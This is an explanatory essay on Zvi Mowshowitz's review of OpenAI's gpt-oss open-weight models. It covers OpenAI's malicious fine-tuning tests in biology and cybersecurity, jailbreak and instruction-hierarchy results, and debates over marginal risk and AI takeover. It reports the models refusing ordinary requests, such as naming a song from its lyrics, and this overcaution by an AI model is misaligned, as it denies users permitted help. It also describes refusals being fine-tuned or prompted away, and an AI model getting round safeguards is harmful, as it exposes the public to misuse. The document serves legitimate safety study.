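# Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment of OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight release

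## What did OpenAI release, and what did Mowshowitz conclude?

gpt-oss is a pair of language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. Anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and alter them. OpenAI had not released a language model on those terms since GPT-2 in 2019. Three days later the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the pair on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025). He approved of much of the safety testing and thought the release a huge mistake.

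Mowshowitz is an American former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering who now writes mainly about new developments in AI. For his long model reviews, he spends a few days after a launch collecting the developer's documents, test scores and users' reactions, then quotes them at length and comments as he goes.

### What open weights are

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values the developer finds by training. The developers of most leading models keep the weights private on their own servers, and users send text there and get text back. The developer can therefore filter requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, fix faults quickly, or withdraw the model altogether.

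Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour or skills. Reuters, in *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, distinguished this from full open source, where the developer also releases the source code, training data and methods. gpt-oss is open-weight only, though many people, including Altman, loosely call such models "open source". OpenAI published the weights and some code for running them, but not the training data. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that Mowshowitz summed up as "essentially no restrictions".

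Nobody can undo such a release, because the copies sit on machines the developer does not control. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the models, that a determined attacker could fine-tune away the models' refusals or train them directly for harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Safety testing could therefore affect the decision to release the models only if it was done beforehand.

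### How OpenAI came to release

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its language models closed. The analyst Benedict Evans recalled that the company presented this as the responsible choice, claiming that open release was too dangerous. Closed models also let OpenAI charge for access, as Gordon (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*. According to Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, another reason the company gave was that developers in China would borrow from its work to strengthen their own. Mowshowitz would later raise a similar objection.

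In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step in writing before it answers. It performed at the level of Western rivals, and other Chinese developers followed with open models. Shortly afterwards, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing weights during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that it was not the company's highest priority. Later press accounts tended to omit these two qualifications, but the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) preserved the whole answer.

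By 31 March, Altman had announced plans to release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attributed the decision to customers. In a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced, he said start-ups and developers had asked for things such as fine-tuning for specialised tasks, running models on their own premises and full control of their data. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that value was moving from models to the systems businesses build around them, and that OpenAI wanted a presence there. He also guessed that the model would be big but not too big, since OpenAI could not afford to compete with its own paid products.

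Altman then delayed the model twice. On 10 June he wrote that it would come "later this summer but not June" because the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is delaying its next model*. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again without giving a new date. He wrote that the team needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and BGR, in *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, quoted his reason for caution: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, made the same point, writing that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

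The White House backed open models in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July while gpt-oss was awaiting release. FedScoop quoted the plan's call for "leading open models founded on American values". OpenAI released gpt-oss thirteen days after the plan. On 7 August it released GPT-5, its new closed flagship, and most of the attention shifted to that model.

### Altman's case for the release

Altman published a statement with the models, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full. Altman called gpt-oss the result of billions of dollars of research and said OpenAI expected giving it away to do far more good than bad. As an example, he wrote that the larger model does about as well on difficult health questions as o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. OpenAI's own results support this, at least on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, where the larger model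 scored close behind o3 and well ahead of several of OpenAI's other closed models.

Altman's statement mainly argued for individual control. He thought most people would keep using a convenient service like ChatGPT, but that anyone who needed to should be able to "directly control and modify their own AI". He called the privacy benefits obvious. A hospital or bank that runs the model on its own machines, for example, need not send its records to anyone. He also hoped for new kinds of research and new products from people who could not have done such work before, and he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

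In the announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI added that open models help poorer countries and small organisations that cannot pay for closed ones. It also said it had chosen not to train the models' written reasoning to look acceptable, because such training makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and that outside safety researchers could now build systems to monitor that reasoning.

Altman was blunter about competition when he spoke to CNBC later that month. He said that without the release, the world was heading towards building mostly on Chinese open models. In the rest of the remark, reported by NDTV, he said this was not the only factor, "but that loomed large".

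### The two models

Both are text-only reasoning models with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, the "experts", and a router that picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger model therefore uses only about 4 per cent of its parameters on each token, which makes it fast and cheap to run for its size. The figures below come from OpenAI's model card, except for the comparison in the last row, which comes from OpenAI's announcement.

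| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts in each layer | 128, of which 4 work on a token | 32, of which 4 work on a token |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory needed | 80 GB (one data-centre chip) | 16 GB |
| Closed OpenAI model of similar strength, by OpenAI's account | o4-mini | o3-mini |

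All the parameters, including idle ones, still have to fit in memory. OpenAI made them fit by storing most of them at low precision, 4.25 bits each. At the more usual 16 bits, the larger model would take up about 234 GB and need several chips. The smaller model fits on a good laptop. Willison (2025) ran it on his Mac on release day and reported in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* that it used about 12 GB of memory.

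Users can set how long the models reason before answering. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model, without outside tools, solved 50.4 per cent of the problems at the low setting and 92.5 per cent at the high one.

OpenAI's main claim was that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3, on core reasoning tests. In the model card, OpenAI used the more careful word "approaches". On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 per cent and o4-mini 81.4. The gap was wider on a general-knowledge test in fourteen languages, where gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3 per cent and o4-mini 85.2. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025) the day after the release, ranked gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini and below o4-mini. The firm called it the most intelligent American open-weight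 model but placed it behind DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which are both considerably bigger.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia H100 chip), and training gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. Mowshowitz estimated the larger model's compute cost at $4.2 million to $8.4 million, equivalent to renting the chips at $2 to $4 an hour, and the smaller model's at a tenth of that. Willison got a wider range for the larger model, $4.2 million to $23.1 million, because he started from a survey of rental prices that ran up to $11 an hour. Mowshowitz chose his basis because people had used it for DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million figure, and he also cited an all-in estimate of $13 million.

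None of these sums includes the research behind the models, and Mowshowitz thought that collecting the data and working out how to train on it was the real expense. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis observed that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components, which let it release something useful without leaking what powers its closed models, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. Mowshowitz agreed that the "secret sauce" was not in the architecture. He thought it was in the data and the details of training, and he worried about what outsiders could recover of those from the finished models.

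### The verdict

Mowshowitz published the review on 8 August, the day after GPT-5 came out, which explains the title. He said he wasn't responsible for the timing, because OpenAI chose its launch dates and reports on a new model take several days to gather.

Mowshowitz wrote that the gpt-oss models seemed to be "clearly good models in their targeted reasoning domains", chiefly mathematics, science and coding. Outside those domains, he found many reports of problems, including limited general knowledge and intrusive safety refusals. He was tentative about some of these criticisms because open-weight models perform badly when hosts set them up incorrectly, and there were signs that many had.

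Mowshowitz was more positive about OpenAI's safety testing than he usually is about open releases. He said developers such as Meta and DeepSeek run a quick evaluation at best, then publish the weights permanently and see what happens. OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model the way an attacker might and measured the result before deciding whether to release it. "Finally, someone is at least attempting to take this seriously," he wrote. When another commentator, David Manheim, said OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, Mowshowitz agreed only that it had acted as responsibly "as one could in practice expect".

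He still thought OpenAI should not have released the models, for a reason that had little to do with what the tests measured. Even setting aside the added danger of direct misuse, he wrote, OpenAI had "made a huge mistake", and so had everyone who urged the release in the name of American leadership in open models. He expected Chinese developers to train their own models on the outputs of gpt-oss and to work out much of OpenAI's method from it. He added that he would love to be wrong, and asked readers to decide in advance what they would conclude if he turned out to be right.

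Mowshowitz's objection to releasing these models did not extend to every open model. He had hoped for something smaller, ideally small enough for an ordinary phone. He argued that people really do need an open model on a phone, and that a smaller model is both less useful to a malicious user and less worth copying from. He was glad, for the same reason, that OpenAI had stopped at 120b. Altman advertised the smaller model as able to run on a phone, and Willison's *Video of GPT-OSS 20B running on a phone* linked to a demonstration in October 2025. But the model needed 16 GB of memory, more than most phones had that year, so Mowshowitz's hope went largely unmet.

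Mowshowitz ends the review by explaining why he thinks OpenAI released the models. Early on, he wrote that the company had "caved under various pressures". At the end he puts it more strongly, saying it felt to him as though OpenAI "got gaslit into releasing open models". In his account, people in high places were talking about American leadership, opinion on Twitter pushed the same way, the company felt like the villain for the wrong reasons, "and they folded".

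Mowshowitz presented this as an impression, and the public record supports part of it. Altman's remark about Chinese models is good evidence of competitive pressure. Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the decision, because the Action Plan appeared almost four months after OpenAI announced the model. At most, the plan made a reversal more awkward. "Gaslit" is a stronger claim still, because it implies that others talked OpenAI out of a correct view of its own position. Evans thought Altman had made a colder calculation that relevance might matter more than principle, after Meta and then Chinese companies filled the space OpenAI had left. Lightcap's customers are also evidence for Evans's reading. The sequence of events is consistent with both readings.

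Altman and Mowshowitz were both worried about competition from Chinese models. Altman released gpt-oss so that the world would not build on those models, but Mowshowitz expected the release to improve them.

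## How did OpenAI test the worst case, and did the tests persuade him?

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested for misuse by sending the finished model dangerous requests and counting how often it refused. That count is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the model after fine-tuning it.

The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one of OpenAI's own tests, a set of long-form questions about creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy outscored human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI made such copies and what the copies could do.

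### The models as released

OpenAI also ran the usual tests on the unmodified models. These still matter to companies that host gpt-oss for customers and want it to behave well.

Mowshowitz thought the refusal figures were great. OpenAI's older set of forbidden requests had become too easy to reveal differences between models, so OpenAI added a harder set based on realistic conversations with many turns. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers more often than o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories. On threatening harassment, for example, the rates were 83.2 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 69.5 per cent for o4-mini. gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse than o4-mini on requests for help with violent wrongdoing. Both gpt-oss models held up about as well as o4-mini against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing.

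The results were weaker on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should obey the company deploying it over the person typing to it. In one test, the deployer told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and the user tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The 120b model resisted 78.0 per cent of the time and the 20b model 63.9 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for o4-mini. Mowshowitz judged that the 120b model did "okay" and the 20b model did poorly. He thought it was fine to test only the unmodified models here, since a company that alters its own copy and breaks this protection is responsible for the result.

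Mowshowitz called the hallucination results "not great". On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b without web access answered 16.8 per cent correctly and 78.2 per cent incorrectly. The figures were 6.7 per cent correct and 91.4 per cent incorrect for gpt-oss-20b, and 23.4 and 75.0 for o4-mini. OpenAI said that smaller models know less about the world and so make more up, and that looking things up online helps. In a comment under Mowshowitz's review, a reader who had tried both models described gpt-oss as "ignorant about its own ignorance".

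Users also complained about needless refusals. One typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get the model to name the song, apparently because it avoided reproducing lyrics so strongly. Mowshowitz found this irritating but understandable. He argued that attackers have more ways to get at an open model, so its developer must either make the defences more annoying or give up early, as he thought most open-weight developers do. Users were already posting ways around the refusals when he wrote his review.

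### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues trained the model as an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assume an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can train an existing one much further.

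The team trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The team first trained a version to stop refusing requests. That version refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability.

OpenAI then tried to raise the model's skill in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. Assembling some of that material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the result is a generous estimate of what a novice could achieve. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles.

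OpenAI chose these two areas because it thought an attacker might plausibly push the model to High capability in them. High is a level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure severe risks from its models and decide what safeguards they need. A model at that level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, that means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but OpenAI left that out of the fine-tuning because the team considered the model far from High there.

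The study compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 and, in biology, with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 helps show whether gpt-oss could be dangerous in absolute terms, and the comparison with the open models helps show whether it would add to what anyone could already download. Mowshowitz approved of using both comparisons as limits and of applying them to the fine-tuned version. He thought this seemed the right rule if OpenAI had to release open models at all, provided "getting different answers would have meant not releasing".

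OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but not far below in biology. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach that level (Fortune, 2025). When gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating one newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored just below o3 would therefore also be close to the High threshold.

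### The biology results

The table shows the results Wallace and colleagues reported for OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert score for TroubleshootingBench comes from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
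| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | The mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The mistake in an unpublished procedure from an expert's own laboratory work | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |

Even the single point over o3 is doubtful, because OpenAI's model card shows o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well. The two sets of figures do not match exactly because the model card covers the release version of gpt-oss and the study covers a slightly earlier one.

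The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions but much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. No model reached the expert score on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench. The team had noticed this weakness in early experiments and used the exercises in finding mistakes to address it, but the weakness remained after the extra training.

For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then introduced a mistake and described what would go wrong. A model therefore could not have memorised the answers or looked them up. The final set had 52 procedures with three questions each. Both the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the original did better than the other open models, by a statistically significant margin.

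SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, problems in virology experiments, and knowledge that only a few experts have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tested the model manually and on longer design tasks, and OpenAI reported that across the whole assessment the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

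Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss on its own tests and concluded that they had caught up with the fine-tuned model. Its claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models in biology therefore depends heavily on two models that came out partway through the testing.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. A determined attacker could have improved those models too, so the study underestimates how dangerous they already were. This exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss added, which biases the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion. Refusals did not distort the comparison much, because OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get answers from the rivals on the one test where refusals were common.

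The study could also have underestimated gpt-oss. The team had limited data and gave the model fairly simple tools. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the team did not test the effect of an attacker adding it back. Some indirect evidence suggested that this would not help much. OpenAI trained o4-mini without the same reduction in biology data, yet it was no better at biology than gpt-oss once both had stopped refusing. But that compares two different models, and the team still listed the missing experiment among the study's limitations.

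### The cybersecurity results

OpenAI tested hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and left it 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out a whole operation. Every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent on these without hints.

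Wallace and colleagues attributed the small gain to two things: the original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and the fine-tuned model made little use of the web. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, as it misjudged how long commands would take, dropped promising approaches and guessed answers. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general computer tasks, and training on a few hundred puzzles did not correct these errors.

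An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

On cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had again cited Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as comparable, but the study has no cybersecurity scores for either. The evidence that gpt-oss added little to open models' hacking ability is therefore weaker than the evidence on biology, although gpt-oss's low scores made the question less pressing.

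### Mowshowitz's doubts about biology

The tests persuaded Mowshowitz that OpenAI had asked the right questions. He thought any safety test of an open model had to include fine-tuning: "If you don't do it, did you even safety test?" He wanted developers to do the same with closed models and said it would be amazing if that became the gold standard.

He was less convinced by the answer on biology. After quoting OpenAI's statement that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 had caught up, he replied "I dunno, man" and showed a chart with what looked to him like "a potentially substantial jump", though he said the jump was less prominent on other tests. He did not name the test in the chart, but it was most likely TroubleshootingBench, the only one where gpt-oss clearly beat all the other open models.

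If so, he had picked the result that least fits OpenAI's conclusion. It comes from a test of practical troubleshooting, the skill on which the models were furthest behind experts, and neither gpt-oss nor its rivals could have memorised the answers. The result still calls for caution, because the test has only 52 procedures, the rivals had no fine-tuning, and even o3 scored below the experts. OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-oss led on some tests and argued that no single open model was consistently ahead. It did not define "significant", so it is unclear whether one clear lead out of four counts as a significant advance.

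Mowshowitz also thought the scores might miss a practical advantage of gpt-oss, which someone who wants to misuse a model could run faster, more cheaply and on less hardware than Kimi K2 or Qwen3. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and Qwen3 uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion on each token, roughly four times as many as gpt-oss-120b. He said it was not clear that this mattered for malicious use. Wallace and colleagues also left the point open, listing ease of running and fine-tuning among the unmeasured factors that might affect the danger. The cost of running Kimi K2 would hardly hold back an attacker with the study's seven-figure budget, so the difference probably matters most for people with much less money.

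### The outside reviewers

OpenAI showed its plans to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang before running the final experiments. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It published a summary of its changes and its reasons for turning down three requests that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, credited the company for fine-tuning gpt-oss, getting useful outside feedback and being open about which advice it took. But he wrote that OpenAI had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models and had not kept the promise. A few weeks after he pointed this out, he said, OpenAI quietly removed the commitment.

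METR published its own account in October 2025. METR had made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and concluded that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's table lists eight as adopted, probably because METR did not count an urgent one that it considered only partly addressed.

The review improved the study in ways that affected the results. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA because it was the only biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it seemed especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also created TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviewers, and that test produced the result that probably worried Mowshowitz.

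OpenAI limited METR to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 business days. The early results OpenAI shared with METR came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet done the work on gpt-oss. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility that a biology start-up would heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and then publish the result for others to build on.

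OpenAI only partly met one of METR's urgent requests, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI first answered that it decides by "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Readers of the study can therefore check that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

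METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR said the approval process had not changed its conclusions, but that it had made one material edit at OpenAI's request. Its discussion of these same criteria had originally mentioned differences between the published study and an early draft, which OpenAI considered confidential.

The missing thresholds also make it hard to tell whether OpenAI met Mowshowitz's condition that different answers would have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues ended their August 2025 abstract by saying that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version presented at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) instead said that the results "led us to believe that the net new harm" from the release was limited. The change may only reflect an editor's or reviewer's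 preference, but the new abstract no longer links the tests to the decision.

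## Is it enough that a release adds little to existing danger?

OpenAI defended the release partly by arguing that people could already download models about as dangerous. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what available models already make possible. Absolute risk is the total harm a model makes possible, whatever else is available. A second copy of a very dangerous model carries almost no marginal risk, but its absolute risk is high because whoever holds it can still do great damage.

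### The two thresholds

Mowshowitz drew a two-part rule from OpenAI's model card. A developer should not release a model if a fine-tuned version of it passes an absolute threshold, in this case High capability, or makes matters substantially worse than they already are.

Mowshowitz accepted the relative test because once someone else has made the situation dangerous, "matching them doesn't make it that much worse". An attacker who can already download Kimi K2 gains little from another model of the same strength, so a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of its release without removing any capability the attacker already has.

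But he worried about what "substantially" would mean in practice, and that careless developers would determine what careful ones could release. As careless developers "ratchet up their capabilities", he wrote, "you get to do so as well". He thought gpt-oss might be an example. OpenAI seemed to have made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model, then released it because it was better than the alternatives but not by too much. He added that the process could then repeat.

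Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel made a similar criticism in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, writing that OpenAI's approach might seem sensible but relied on "a moving target".

### How small steps add up

An example shows the problem. Suppose researchers could measure danger on a single scale, with the High threshold at 60 and the best open model at 45. Suppose also that developers agree that a new release may exceed the highest open-model score so far by at most 4 points.

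| Release | Best score before | New score | Relative test: adds no more than 4 | Absolute test: stays below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 49 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 49 | 53 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 53 | 57 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 57 | 61 | Pass | Fail |

Four releases would add 16 points in total, and each would pass the relative test. Only the last would fail the absolute test. The releases could come from four different companies, all following the rule. If the companies had compared every new model with the original 45, the second release would have failed the relative test because it would have been 8 points higher.

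Real measurements are much less precise than this. Wallace and colleagues reported that some of their margins of error were several percentage points wide, so a real gain of 4 points might not show up. The absolute test depends on similarly noisy measurements and on thresholds that OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI's researchers give the same warning in the limitations section of their study. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any obvious jump. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable.

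Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has since endorsed this view in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al.), which it published with the safety organisation Concordia AI in November 2026. The framework recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed where the threshold for release should be. It also suggests a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones. In the example above, a threshold of 55 for open models would have stopped the third release.

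### When a rival crosses the line first

The absolute test stops the ratchet only if developers keep to it when their rivals do not. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does fix the High threshold for biology. OpenAI judges a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so newer models from other companies cannot raise the threshold.

They can, however, change what OpenAI requires of a model above the High threshold. Before deploying such a model, OpenAI normally requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Against malicious users, the framework suggests monitoring, access limited to trusted people, and refusals that withstand jailbreaks. Open release rules out the first two, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals, so it is hard to see how an open-weight High model could normally meet the requirement.

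A section headed "Marginal risk" provides an exception. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

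So the framework let OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release, though not automatically. OpenAI didn't need the exception for gpt-oss, which it judged to be below High. But the exception weakens the absolute test exactly when the relative test has already failed. If a careless company in the same example published a model scoring 65, OpenAI's 61 would still be High, but OpenAI could argue that releasing it adds no meaningful risk. The absolute test, the only one that stopped the fourth release, would then also become a comparison with rivals.

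The third condition would still make an open release difficult. OpenAI would have to show that its model had a protection that the rival's model lacked, and that this protection survived fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might be such a protection, but OpenAI found little sign that its filtering had reduced gpt-oss's ability in biology.

Mowshowitz had already discussed this exception in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of the policy, under the heading "But Mom, Everyone Is Doing It". He thought the logic reasonable and liked the requirement to admit the change publicly. He also wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it was doing and why that raised the risk so much. He wanted a stricter third condition, so that two companies could not each claim the other was reckless. He suggested, for example, that OpenAI's model should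 be no more capable than the rival's and have every protection the rival's had and more, with a trusted third party to check. He warned that the exception as written would be easy to use as an excuse, especially when the competitor was well behind.

### Greenblatt's case for the release

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought gpt-oss might be more dangerous than OpenAI said but still tentatively supported the release. He estimated about a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High in biology, a figure Mowshowitz relayed, and guessed 35 per cent for o3. This weakens the main comparison in OpenAI's study, because scoring below o3 does not show that a model is below High if o3 itself might be High.

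Greenblatt agreed that the tests gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better at biology than other open models. He thought the overall level of risk mattered more if developers were to avoid a race to the bottom.

He estimated that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. An expected number is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so it can be in the thousands even if the most likely outcome is no deaths. Greenblatt puts the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million. If the whole estimate came from the chance of one pandemic that size, that chance would be about 1 in 15,000. He said his estimate would be higher if other developers were always at least as careful as OpenAI, because fewer comparable models would be available.

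He had explained why he might accept such harm in a June 2025 essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. The essay is about models that can definitely give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons. He guessed that releasing such models openly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world that had only well-protected closed models. He valued the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits would be as large.

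His case for release depends on the greater danger that future AI systems will escape human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study how models work internally and retrain them freely, which he expected to improve safety research. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths, but he was troubled by the trade, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and would not campaign for it.

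Mowshowitz put expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Cutting that risk by one part in 800,000 would save roughly 2,000 lives in expectation, enough to offset his estimate of the harm from gpt-oss. An increase of the same size would double the harm. The argument therefore depends on whether open releases make a takeover more or less likely, which is very hard to measure.

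Greenblatt acknowledged that open models could also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thought was probably bad. He considered a release harmful if it revealed important training advances that competitors did not already have, but added that most AI companies leak so much that this is rarely decisive. Mowshowitz worried about releases revealing such advances. He reported Greenblatt's conclusion about gpt-oss in his review but did not respond to it.

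### Setting a precedent

Greenblatt was unconvinced by some people's argument for opposing open releases while the models are still fairly harmless, to set a precedent for when they are not. He thought campaigners would be picking a large fight, for a doubtful gain, over a demand they did not fully believe in. Open models are popular with influential groups, and he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to keep releasing models once the models became much more dangerous. He preferred to press companies to keep their existing safety promises, test their models properly and be honest about the results.

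Mowshowitz conceded that if Meta and the Chinese developers were going to release whatever they liked, OpenAI's small improvement hardly mattered, because it would not set off further releases. A rule of "no better at all", he wrote, would have to be a shared norm. A company that follows such a rule alone gives up its own release without stopping anyone else's.

Mowshowitz did not say how to establish the norm. But if it has to be in place before the dangerous models arrive, someone must argue for it while the available models are still fairly safe, and this is the campaign Greenblatt advised against. Mowshowitz's concession is also in tension with his main objection to gpt-oss. If Chinese developers could use gpt-oss to improve their own models, OpenAI's release would affect what they released next.

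There was little sign of a shared norm in 2025. Within weeks of gpt-oss, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable safety tests. In a considerable change from this, Tse and colleagues' guidelines from Concordia AI and Z.AI call for worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning before any open release of a frontier model, and for suspending the release if the model crosses a red line. A model that surpasses the best closed ones would need the most intensive testing but could still be released if it passed, so the guidelines do not adopt the "no better at all" standard.

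They also describe how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3. The company cited the risk of misuse and gave access first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This supports Greenblatt's guess that developers would become more cautious even without a campaign against early releases, although Z.AI did still publish the weights.

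### Was gpt-oss too weak to be dangerous?

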